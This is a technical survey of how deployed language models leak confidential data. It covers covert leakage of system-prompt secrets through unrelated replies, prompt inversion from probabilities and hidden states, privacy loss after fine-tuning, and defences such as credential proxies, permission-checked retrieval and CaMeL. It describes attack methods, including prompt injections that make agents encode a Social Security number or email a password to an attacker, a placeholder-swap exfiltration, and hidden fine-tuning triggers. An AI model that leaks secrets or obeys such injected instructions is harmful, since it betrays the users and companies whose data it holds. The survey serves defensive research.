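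Fairoze and colleagues tested this explanation by putting several other numbers of the same length in the context. The decoder recovered the protected number but did no better than chance on the others. Gemini never wrote the protected number, and Opus wrote it 2 to 11 times less often than the others. Across the eight models, those that avoided their protected numbers more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't, and the order among the three leakiest is uninformative.

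The wording of the instruction had a large effect. When the prompt gave the secret and added only "Keep it private", the decoder got 5 percent of Opus's digits right. With a long, formal policy that forbade any output or encoding of the "protected value", it got 64 percent. GPT-5.4 showed a similar increase, while Gemini leaked heavily under every wording. These results don't show that a casual instruction is safe, because the comparison used only ten codes and a decoder trained on a different instruction. The decoder's 5 percent is below the 10 percent expected by chance, which suggests that it misread the replies, and a decoder trained on the short instruction might have recovered more.

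A model can also reveal a hidden word by avoiding a subject it usually writes about. When told to hide a word, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was. But it set the story that hid "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room, so anyone who had read the other 14 could probably have guessed the word.

### Counting the bits in a PIN

An attacker with a copy of the model doesn't need to train a decoder, because the model can calculate how probable a reply would be under each possible secret. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and told it not to reveal the password. They asked for ten random even numbers between 0 and 9999. They then inserted each candidate PIN $s$ into the same prompt, written $c(s)$, and computed

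$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{T_i}\log P\big(y^{(i)} \mid c(s)\big),$$

where $y^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th list and $T_i$ its length in tokens. The PIN with the highest score is the one that best explains the lists.

To exclude obvious copying, they threw out every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. From the 20 or so lists left for each PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly. The right PIN was among the top five candidates in 36 cases and among the top ten in 42. In four of the other cases, their search never considered the right PIN, so a more thorough search might have identified more PINs.

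Information theory gives a sense of how much each list reveals. A random four-digit PIN holds $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. Suppose that someone who knows the PIN wants to tell it to an attacker who has already ranked the candidates. It is enough to say whether the PIN is first, between second and fifth, between sixth and tenth, or lower, and then give its place within that group. With the results above, the average length of this message is about

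$$1.8 + 0.24 \times 2 + 0.12 \times 2.3 + 0.16 \times 13.3 \approx 4.7 \text{ bits}.$$

Naming the group takes 1.8 bits, and the other terms are the bits needed to name the place. The lists must therefore have supplied at least $13.3 - 4.7 = 8.6$ bits, or about 0.43 bits each. A list of ten random even numbers contains around 120 bits of randomness, so an attacker who collects 20 lists needs less than half a percent of that from each. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 PINs.

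Unlike the commercial models, Qwen3-8B does not seem to have avoided its PIN, and may have produced it more often instead. In one set of tests, about 2 percent of its lists contained the exact PIN, while a uniformly random list would contain a given even number 0.2 percent of the time. However, one of the four PINs in those tests was 1234, which a model might produce often anyway. An attacker who compares probabilities can use any change that depends on the PIN, without knowing whether it makes the PIN more or less likely to appear.

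Stricter instructions reduced this leakage but did not end it. In a test with four PINs and a prompt without a password, a single list of numbers was enough to identify which of the five prompts had produced it 79 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Accuracy fell to 60 percent with an instruction not to let the password affect the numbers, and to 44 percent with a warning that someone would check the output for leaks. Fairoze and colleagues found the opposite with Opus, perhaps because the instructions here asked the model to behave normally, while the long policy mostly listed things it must not write.

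When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for integers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN, and accuracy in identifying the PIN dropped to chance. The same method was also less successful on other models. It found one of six PINs in Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six in OLMo-2-7B, although it did better than chance on both when choosing from only a few candidates.

A PIN is convenient because an attacker can list all the possibilities. Hu, Koyejo and Potts recovered prompts without such a list. If $s^*$ is the true prompt, the average loss of the model on the replies under another prompt $s$ is

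$$\mathcal{L}(s) = H + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid q, s^*)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid q, s)\big),$$

averaged over requests. $H$ is the entropy of the replies, which no choice of $s$ can change, and the second term is zero for the true prompt. By the theorem about output probabilities, it is almost surely positive for any other. The search for the prompt thus becomes a search for the lowest loss.

Researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to love an animal, collected 10,000 number sequences it generated, and searched for a prompt that made those sequences probable. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt they found named the right animal. One of the prompts found for cats began by describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The search recovered the original prompt's meaning but not its wording, so it would expose a secret fact, such as a discount limit, more readily than the text of a novel. The original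 prompt also told the model to let its love of the animal influence its answers, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can keep a secret.

### What the attacker needs

Fairoze and colleagues state two assumptions. The attacker must know the secret's length, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The prompt must also single out the value as protected, because a vague instruction to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid. They also tested a more realistic prompt, with the code in a memory file among many other numbers. For two-digit codes, recovery fell from 38 to 3 percent for Opus and from 49 to 1 percent, the rate expected from guessing, for GPT-5.4. It stayed at around 60 percent for Gemini.

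The attacker also needs many replies produced with the same secret, and many more from a model whose secret the attacker controls. Fairoze and colleagues estimated that training a decoder on Opus costs about $54 for two-digit codes and about $5,000 for four-digit codes with the adaptive method. But an attacker pays this once per model and can then use the decoder against every company that deploys that model. Bhardwaj and colleagues' attack requires the weights and a close approximation of the prompt around the PIN, so it doesn't work on a commercial model. The results were much worse when they used Phi or OLMo to score lists written by Qwen.

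For the dental supplier, the discount limit is a poor target for these methods, since a customer can find it in seven questions. The margin is a better target because it has two digits, stays the same for months, and the company might well label it confidential. If the line about it stands alone in a short prompt on Opus, a patient competitor could probably get it. A password that changes with each conversation would be much harder to recover, because the attacker couldn't combine replies across conversations.

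An attacker who can get the model to follow instructions to encode the secret in its output can extract far more than one who only reads its normal replies.

The newest models in these studies, such as Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, and no one seems to have repeated the tests on their successors. Some results suggest that better models leak more. Holtzman and West found no leakage in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters but an accuracy of 84 percent with 70 billion, and Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar jump. Fairoze and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its training after the base stage. A decoder trying to recover a two-digit code starts with 6.6 bits of uncertainty. With the base model's text, 2.91 bits remained, so by this measure more than half of the code already leaked, and later training reduced the remainder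 to 1.37 bits. But in the story test, GPT-5.4 leaked less than Llama 4, so size and skill alone don't determine how much a model leaks. A developer who trained against this leakage might well reduce it.

### Prompts recovered from probabilities and hidden states

Sampled text shows an attacker only roughly what a model's probabilities are. Some services also return the probabilities themselves, which reveal far more. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to recover prompts from these probabilities. They trained a small model to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities for the first token of the reply. It exactly reproduced 27 percent of the prompts given to Llama 2 7B, which were at most 64 tokens long.

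Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered prompts from a model's next-token probabilities at a series of steps in its reply, because some parts of a prompt affect only later parts of the reply. This is practical because the model computes the probabilities of all tokens at each step from a single internal vector, so a few thousand of them contain all the information in the full set. The method recovered 51 percent of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, and 60 percent of a set of requests for code. On Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered 33 and 22 percent. They suspect the rates were lower because Llama 3 Instruct had more thorough training in safety and instruction-following.

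The hidden states, the activations at each token, reveal the most. Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into a procedure called SIPIT. The hidden state at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so someone who has the weights and all the hidden states of one layer can proceed as follows:

1. Try tokens as the first word until one produces the first hidden state.
2. Keep that token, and try tokens in second place until one produces the second hidden state.
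3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

Recovering a prompt of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ takes at most $TV$ attempts, and a gradient-guided search needs far fewer. SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every ten-token prompt tested on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits.

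*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no two prompts with the same final state in Llama 3 or Qwen models, even with the activations rounded to eight bits. Some prompts did share a final state at four bits, and the hardest pairs to tell apart became harder as the context got longer. In principle, the state at the last token determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues had no efficient way to recover the prompt from that state alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the states at all positions and also attributes the difficulty to computation, since only one answer is correct.

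An attacker with this kind of access can therefore read any text in the context, whether or not the model uses it. Claim C is true for that attacker, but only because a company that shares the hidden states is doing nearly the same thing as sharing the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that stored or transmitted hidden states deserve the same legal protection as the text. Most customers never see hidden states, so the number lists and stories are better evidence about an ordinary chatbot.

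### Noise and its cost

The attacks rely on small differences in probability, so a company could try to hide those differences by adding noise. Bhardwaj and colleagues added random amounts to Qwen's scores for the 22 tokens it uses to write numbers. They recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with noise of standard deviation 2, and none with noise of standard deviation 4.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as the researchers point out, the run without noise used 16-bit weights and the noisy runs used 8-bit weights. In the main experiment, which used 8-bit weights and no noise, they recovered 48 percent of PINs. At that rate, they would by chance recover at most one of six PINs about 13 percent of the time and none about 2 percent, so only the stronger noise clearly seems to have helped.

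On Wikipedia text, the weaker noise raised perplexity (lower is better) from 8.3 to 8.8, and the stronger noise raised it to 10.3. Adding noise to every token raised it much further, to 19 and 252. Most words in an encyclopedia aren't numbers, so this test understates the harm to someone who needs correct numbers. The supplier's chatbot mainly quotes prices and order totals, and noise strong enough to hide a PIN would also corrupt those.

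Noise only slows an attacker down. If it halves the secret's effect on a reply's probability, the attacker needs about four times as many replies. This might help a company that limits how many replies each customer can collect, but an attacker can open several accounts.

Other changes to how a service picks tokens have a similar trade-off. Morris and colleagues tried flattening the probabilities, sharpening them and cutting off the unlikely tokens. Each made prompts harder to recover but also made the output less faithful to the model's real distribution. They recommended always choosing the most probable token and returning only text. The same request then always gets the same reply, which removes variety for customers. An attacker learns nothing by repeating a request but can still learn more by sending different ones.

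Holtzman and West tried to reduce leakage of a secret word by telling the model to focus on a second word as a decoy. With Llama 4, the reader's accuracy fell to 51 percent on the secret and was 71 percent on the decoy. The decoy didn't reduce leakage of the secret with Sonnet, and only partly reduced it with Opus and DeepSeek.

Fairoze and colleagues think a real solution would require training the model to meet the no-leakage condition, which none of these defences does. If the secret is a two-digit number, a developer could swap it many times during training and penalise any change in the replies to unrelated requests. For secrets in free text, nobody knows all the alternatives to swap in, and training on many examples may or may not carry over to new ones.

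A fair test of such a model would also include requests where it should use the secret, which the three studies left out. GPT-5.4 nano did well at keeping its four-digit codes secret, but nobody checked whether it could use a code correctly for someone with permission. A model that makes little use of its prompt would pass the same test. Until someone measures both secrecy and permitted use, the simplest way for the supplier to keep its margin out of a reply about gloves is to leave the margin out of the prompt.

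## Assistants that lose discretion after unrelated fine-tuning

The dental supplier can keep its margin out of the chatbot's prompt because the chatbot doesn't need it. An assistant that handles the staff's email and files is a harder case. It needs a clerk's medical certificate to file her sick-pay claim, but it shouldn't mention her illness when it tells a clinic why an order of gloves is late. Much of the time, current models can share information with one recipient and withhold it from another, but experiments published in 2026 found that fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can make them worse at this.

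### Contextual privacy and two tests of it

Whether it is appropriate to share a fact depends on who receives it and why. Researchers call this contextual privacy, and most rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes each flow by five elements: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and how or on what condition it is passed on. Changing any one of these can make an appropriate flow inappropriate.

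In the main example, John asks an AI agent to help him write to his manager. The agent reads his calendar, which lists a lunch with a recruiter from another company. Telling the manager that John is looking for a new job would break a norm, but it would be acceptable if the agent had found this in the transcript of a meeting the manager attended.

PrivacyLens contains 493 such cases and tests a model on each in two ways. First, the model answers whether sharing the information would be acceptable, and the right answer is always no. Second, the model gets a record of everything the agent has read so far and writes the agent's final message. GPT-4 did well on the questions, but its messages leaked the information in about 26 percent of cases, even when it was told to protect privacy. A model's correct answers about a privacy norm are therefore weak evidence that it will follow the norm.

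The other benchmark, *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), tests assistants that remember their users. It has ten invented people with an average of 147 facts each, and about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. A fact can be necessary for one task and improper to share in another. The stored facts about one user include the date the state suspended a nursing licence. A model negotiating a lease for this user told the landlord about the suspension and its date.

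The benchmark gives a model five attempts at each task. Its violation score is the share of a user's facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where it should withhold them. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model includes. GPT-5 scored 25.1 percent on violations and 56.6 percent on completeness. GPT-4o leaked less (14.8 percent) but included fewer of the necessary facts (44.0 percent).

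These violation scores sound worse than they are, because a single slip counts. If a model reveals a fact with probability $p$ in each message, the chance of at least one slip in $n$ messages is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A typical fact is off limits in about 26 tasks, so it has about 130 chances to leak. A $p$ of only 0.2 percent would be enough to produce GPT-5's score. With about 84 facts to withhold in each task, a $p$ of 0.2 percent means one improper fact in every five or six messages, and the rate would be higher if the same few facts kept leaking. The scoring counts only facts that a message states outright, so it would miss the faint traces that Fairoze and colleagues' decoder detected in routine emails.

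### Two versions of one assistant

In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of six models to be office assistants. They used 3,000 requests, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, and had a language model write two answers to each. In the first answer, the assistant asks before using anything from other files, emails or logs, while in the second it uses whatever it can find. For example, when a user wants a reminder of their last appointment, both answers give the doctor, date and time, but the second also mentions the user's back pain and offers articles about it.

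The researchers then tested both versions on PrivacyLens. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained to use files freely | Trained to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

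Goel and colleagues report that the version that uses files freely lost an average of 70.2 percent of its starting score, while the version that asks first lost less than 1.5 percent. Their table doesn't support the second figure. In it, the six models that learned to ask first lost about 7.5 percent on average, and three of them lost between 14 and 17 percent. The average loss is still far smaller than for the version that uses files freely.

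The gap is harder to interpret. The researchers' published prompt for this test asks only the yes-or-no question, so the models never wrote the email. Random answers would score about 50 percent, but GPT-4o mini scored 1.6 percent because it said yes almost every time. Such scores show a strong tendency to approve, although the paper describes them as near random. The correct answer is no in every case, so the score can't distinguish a model that no longer recognises private information from one that agrees to everything or one that prefers the first option listed.

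The CIMemories test did require the models to write messages, and there the average fall was only 15 percent. In one case, a user asked for a note to her team leader requesting a different project. The original GPT-4.1 referred to changes in her schedule, while the version trained to make free use of files mentioned her "licensing situation" and her reduced hours. About three quarters of this version's leaks were personal identifiers that the task didn't need, usually a home address. The smaller fall is probably a better guide to what a user would notice, but it is based on 100 scenarios. It also depends on a small model, GPT-5 nano, which both classified what was private and checked whether it had leaked.

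Others have questioned the labels in both benchmarks. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had to regenerate the CIMemories labels because the originals weren't public. Their labelling model marked an employee's recovery from addiction as necessary to disclose at a performance review. They also found that the "sensitive" items in PrivacyLens often include exactly what the recipient asked for. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also notes that many labels are missing from the released version of CIMemories. Such errors would affect a model's scores both before and after fine-tuning, so they matter more for the absolute scores than for the drop after fine-tuning.

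Goel and colleagues say that neither training set contains an explicit privacy violation, and a company checking the data for leaks would probably approve it. But the prompt that generated the pairs asked for one answer that respected boundaries and one that crossed them, along with a description of the norm the second answer violated. The models trained on the second kind of answer were therefore learning to ignore boundaries in mild ways during office errands, and they went on to ignore them in much more serious cases.

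### Sympathy, customer support and arithmetic

Data that nobody designed to cross boundaries had a smaller effect. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 examples from each of several existing datasets and ran PrivacyLens again:

| Fine-tuning data | Relative fall, GPT-4o mini | Relative fall, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
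| The same, with irrelevant personal details added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| Customer support on Twitter | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Programs that print their internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems lowered the score by just 1.7 percent. Mathematics problems don't teach caution about other people's files, so this result is better evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to damage discretion than the result for the version that asks first.

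For GPT-4o mini, all four falls are far larger than the 2 percent it lost when trained to ask first. GPT-4.1 mini lost 14 percent after that training, so the 19 percent it lost after customer-support training is not much larger. The fall after training on programs is the most surprising result. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model trained to print every variable comes to treat everything in its context as acceptable to output. They didn't test this explanation against simpler ones, such as the model writing longer responses.

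Ordinary tests would have missed the problem. After the models were trained on sympathetic or customer-support conversations, their scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out malicious tasks, changed by at most 2 percent, and their common-sense scores stayed the same or rose. But fine-tuning may not always leave safety intact. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, a study of small customer-support models, Choudhari and Singh linked training data containing personal details to worse safety as well as more leakage.

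### What changed inside the model

Goel and colleagues looked for the cause in Llama 3 8B, using 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. They converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and compared the probability of the safe answer with that of the leaky one. In the original model, the two were about equally likely until the late layers, where the safe answer became clearly more likely. In the version trained to use files freely, they stayed about equally likely for most of the network, and the leaky answer ended up more likely.

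They also computed a privacy direction for each layer $\ell$,

$$v^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}[h^{\ell}\mid\text{safe}] - \mathbb{E}[h^{\ell}\mid\text{leaky}],$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the layer's activation on a safe or a leaky response. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction before and after fine-tuning, which is 1 if nothing has moved and −1 if the direction has reversed. A similar direction for common-sense questions stayed close to 1 throughout. The privacy direction drifted in layers 25 to 30 and reached −0.75 in the last one.

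The paper concludes that privacy features are unusually fragile. The measurements fit that conclusion but don't show what caused the leaks. Late layers turn the network's internal results into an answer, so a model that has switched from "no" to "yes" will look different there whatever the reason. The common-sense answers had hardly changed, so there was little reason for their direction to move. A causal test would be to restore the old privacy direction in the fine-tuned model and check whether its discretion came back.

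Goel and colleagues removed the 10 percent of training examples that pushed activations furthest against the privacy direction. This reduced the fall in discretion after training on sympathetic conversations from 24.3 to 14.9 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 20.4 to 11.1 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. The direction seems to help find the harmful examples, although removing a random 10 percent would have been a useful comparison.

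A single privacy direction may also be too simple. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports that steering a Llama 3.1 model along one such direction raised leakage on a benchmark from 24.1 to 47.4 percent. Adjusting separate directions for the elements of contextual integrity reduced leakage in most of the models tested.

Fine-tuning probably overrides the original discretion without removing it, much as the wrapper account of fine-tuning would predict. Goel and colleagues trained models to use files freely only if the prompt began with a trigger word. The models leaked more with the trigger word and behaved normally without it. This is also a security risk, because someone could hide such a trigger in a training set and the model would still pass a privacy test that didn't include the trigger.

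### A follow-up with interventions

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 answers that rightly recommend keeping or sharing data, for instance so that other scientists can reproduce a result. They then asked the models about cases such as what an app should do with its users' data. Bad advice rose from 0.2–2.4 percent of answers to 11.9–31.2 percent, while scores on general alignment tests barely changed.

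This supports the main claim of Goel and colleagues but isn't a replication, because the models gave advice about data and had no secrets in their context to leak. The researchers also wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

They attribute this to the network representing the two kinds of question similarly, so that training on one also shifts the other. To test this, they added the average shift from the training questions to the original model's activations on the test questions, and the model gave bad advice. They also made the network's representations of the training questions less similar to those of the test questions during fine-tuning, which prevented much of the damage in most settings. The models then learned the training answers a little less well, which may account for some of the improvement.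 These experiments are still stronger causal evidence than the drifting directions. Bakman and colleagues suspect that the leaks Goel and colleagues found are a special case of the same effect.

### Repairs

When the training data contained equal amounts of the two kinds of office answers, GPT-4o mini's score still fell by 65 percent, compared with 98 percent when every answer used files freely. Bakman and colleagues found that general safety examples didn't reliably help, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. But about 50 good answers from the privacy domain brought the rate of bad advice back to its original level. Putting good examples in the prompt also worked almost completely on the privacy questions.

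So a company can preserve its assistant's discretion with little effort if it knows what kind of information the assistant might start to reveal. The dental supplier might guess that training on chatty sales conversations could make its assistant reveal customers' addresses, and add examples of withholding them. It would be less likely to guess that training on debugging code could make the assistant reveal the clerk's medical certificate.

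Fine-tuning can also improve discretion. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trained agents to decide whether each step was safe, without using any privacy examples. Leakage on the PrivacyLens benchmark fell from 32 to 26 percent for a Qwen2.5 model, which also became slightly more helpful. It fell from 38 to 32 percent for Phi-4, but mostly because that model became less helpful. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) taught discretion directly with about 700 invented examples, which substantially reduced leakage on the same benchmark while preserving usefulness.

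Tamber and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model using the judgements of 599 people. With a reward that took account of those people's explanations, the model leaked in 28.6 percent of scenarios, down from 56.1 percent, and left out necessary information about as often as before. With another reward it leaked slightly less, but the share of messages missing something necessary rose from 53.4 to 62.4 percent.

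### Newer models and repeated checks

No one seems to have repeated the office-assistant experiment on current models, and the newest of the six models tested was GPT-4.1. More recent models leak even without further training. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 leaked in 23.3 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 in 34.1 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 41.4 percent. Asked to give only a general reason for a worker's absence, Gemini told a manager that the worker was in a safehouse under police protection. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the three rates to between 14.5 and 30.3 percent. These rates overstate the risk in everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one of three other models had leaked. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, reports violation rates of 15.8 to 50.9 percent for leading models in simulated office work.

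A company can't infer discretion from how well a model does its job. *Capable but Careless* (2026) found that leakage differed by more than 80 percentage points among agents that were about equally good at their tasks. A model that passed a privacy test before fine-tuning may also fail it afterward, so the company needs to repeat the test after each round, including rounds on unrelated data.

The test should have the model write real messages, including some that require the sensitive fact. The supplier could use the sick-pay claim, which must include the medical certificate, and the email about late gloves, which must leave it out. The model should write each message many times, since GPT-5's violation score on CIMemories rose from 9.6 percent with one attempt per task to 25.1 percent with five. If 300 versions of the glove email contain no leak, the supplier can be 95 percent confident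 that the model leaks in fewer than 1 percent of such emails.

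## Systems that keep confidential data away from the model

If an assistant doesn't have access to a medical certificate when it writes to the clinic, there is no need to test whether it leaks the certificate in those emails. If it does have access, testing 300 emails can show that it rarely leaks the certificate.

Suppose the dental supplier builds an assistant for its own staff. The assistant books couriers with an access key, uses the staff records to answer questions and drafts contracts from a template. The company has also fine-tuned the model on old customer emails so that it writes like the sales team. The quickest way to build the assistant is to put the key, the records and the template in the system prompt and tell the model to keep them secret.

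The company could instead leave the model's abilities alone and control what data it receives. This protects only data that the model never receives for that user. The model may leak anything else, even if it refuses to reveal it when asked. Fairoze and colleagues used prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a model reads) to make an assistant encode a nine-digit Social Security number in its replies. They recovered the whole number in about 74 percent of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model gave the number when asked directly.

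### Keys that the model can use but not read

The assistant needs the courier key to work, but the model has no use for the key's actual characters. A placeholder takes advantage of this:

1. The company stores the key in a vault, outside any environment where the model can run code.
2. The model writes a request to the courier service, with a name such as COURIER_KEY where the key belongs.
3. A proxy, a program that handles all outgoing requests, checks the destination. If the company has approved it for this key, the proxy puts in the real one.
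4. The courier's answer goes back to the model without the key.

Docker's *Credentials*, the documentation for one such product, gives "proxy-managed" as an example of the placeholder that programs find where they expect a key. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved its hosted agents to a similar design. In the old design, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them just by persuading the model to read its own environment.

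The company can replace the key without changing any token the model reads, so the no-leakage condition holds exactly. Neither lists of random numbers nor access to the model's hidden states would help an attacker.

The alternative is to give the model the credentials and trust it not to reveal them. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested this with phishing messages and found that every model leaked some credentials. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked them in 31.2 percent of cases when the user had asked it to log in somewhere. Without such a request, it leaked them in only 1.8 percent of cases but wrongly refused 88.3 percent of legitimate tasks, up from 6.6 percent.

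Placeholders can fail if the proxy doesn't limit where in a request it inserts the real key. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* describes an attack in which a hijacked assistant uses an approved mail service to send a message with the placeholder in its body. The destination is allowed, so the proxy swaps in the real key and the attacker receives it by email. To prevent this, a developer can restrict the swap to one part of the request, such as the header that carries the login.

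A hijacked assistant can also misuse a key it can't read, for example by booking two hundred couriers. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists safeguards a company still needs, including limits on what each key can do and human approval of risky actions. Its test covered one commercial vault in the researchers' own account. The agent completed its call without holding a reusable key, and unrelated sites did not receive one.

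The same idea works for any text that the model doesn't need to read. The model could supply a clinic's name, a price and a delivery date, and ordinary code could insert them into the contract template. The template would then be as safe as the key, but the assistant couldn't answer a salesman's questions about it, such as whether clause 7 covers late deliveries.

### Documents the user may already open

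The model has to read staff records to answer questions about them. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, warns that retrieving whatever best matches a question can turn up sensitive material that the user couldn't open in the usual applications. The danger is greatest when the retrieval software searches with its own account and that account can read everything.

Permission-checked retrieval searches with the user's permissions instead. If $R(d)$ is the set of people allowed to read document $d$, then for user $u$ and question $q$ the model receives

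$$C(u,q) = \text{the } k \text{ documents most similar to } q \text{ among } \{d : u \in R(d)\}.$$

If a clerk may not read a colleague's salary record, the clerk will get the same answers whatever the salary is. The software needs to check permissions before it ranks the documents. If it picked the ten best matches and then dropped four forbidden ones, a clerk who could count the sources would learn that restricted documents on the subject exist.

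*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, describes systems that check a user's role only once, before the search. The review favours adding a second check, on individual names and figures, before any retrieved text reaches the model.

Ordinary code should make these checks. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to enforce access by role and reached 85 percent accuracy on invented roles, which by its researchers' own account isn't good enough to deploy. A database lookup doesn't have this problem, but it is only as good as the permissions in the database. An assistant will find in seconds a salary spreadsheet that may have sat unnoticed in a shared folder for years. The company also has to apply the check to stored answers and memories, or a reply written for the payroll manager could later reach the clerk.

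Correct permissions don't control what a model does with a document after reading it. Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, connected two Llama 3.1 models to a mailbox and a file store. The user asked for a summary of the latest email, which contained an attacker's instructions. The agent found a file with a password in the user's storage and emailed the password to the attacker in 198 of 200 attempts. A permission check would not have prevented this, because the user was allowed to open the file. At least one of 14 attacks worked on each of the ten agents in the wider study. These agents ran on models with at most 72 billion parameters, and some current models resist such attacks much better.

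### Labels that follow the data

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares access control to a gate, which only answers yes or no. Information-flow control goes further by attaching labels to data and checking them wherever the data goes. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use the set of permitted readers as the label. For a text $z$ derived from $x$ and $y$,

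$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y),$$

and the software sends $z$ to a group of recipients $S$ only if $S \subseteq R(z)$.

Suppose the clerk and the payroll manager may read both the medical certificate and the order for gloves, while the clinic may read only the order. If the assistant has read both documents when it writes to the clinic, the software lets only the clerk and the payroll manager read the email, so it blocks it from being sent. It does this even if the email never mentions the illness, which also stops faint traces of the certificate that a filter on wording would miss. But most emails blocked this way would have been harmless. One sensitive document early in a conversation can restrict everything the model writes afterwards, because nobody can tell which tokens of the context influenced which sentence.

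CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces this problem by using two models. If a salesman asks the assistant to email Harlow about its order, a planning model receives only his request and a list of tools. It writes a short program that fetches the order, has a second model summarise it, and sends the summary to Harlow. The second model reads the order but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which, and checks the company's rules before each tool call. Because the planning model never reads the order, instructions hidden there can't add a step to the program.

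In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent gives tasks to others. Across five models, an average of 12.9 percent of prompt injections succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. The rate without CaMeL varied widely by model, with 36.1 percent of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5.

All the attacks that still worked passed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent pasted the summary into its request to a second agent, whose planning model mistook the hidden instruction for part of the user's request and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing data between agents separately from instructions,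 after which none of 4,745 attacks succeeded.

These experiments show that CaMeL can prevent hijacking, but they provide little evidence about confidentiality because the researchers had switched off the rules on where data may go. Even with the rules on, a program can reveal a secret without copying it. For example, it could send "yes" if the margin is above 20 percent and "no" otherwise. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies of this kind. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) describe a loop that contacts a website a secret number of times. If that number were the supplier's margin, anyone who could read the website's log would count 22 visits.

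CaMeL also makes assistants less capable, because the planning model has to commit to a program before the data is read. It can't handle a request like "do whatever Harlow's email asks". On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating data from instructions between agents lowered the success rate of those two by less than one further point.

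A label also has to stay attached to data that the assistant stores for later. In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), an invoice containing an attacker's bank account arrives on Monday, and the user asks the assistant to pay it on Tuesday. The paper's system keeps the label with the stored invoice and shows the planning model only a description of the invoice. With label checks on, no attack in the main test succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. Most of this drop came from rules that stop untrusted data from influencing important actions. If a company only wanted to keep secrets, it could remove those rules, and its assistant might complete more tasks but would be easier to hijack.

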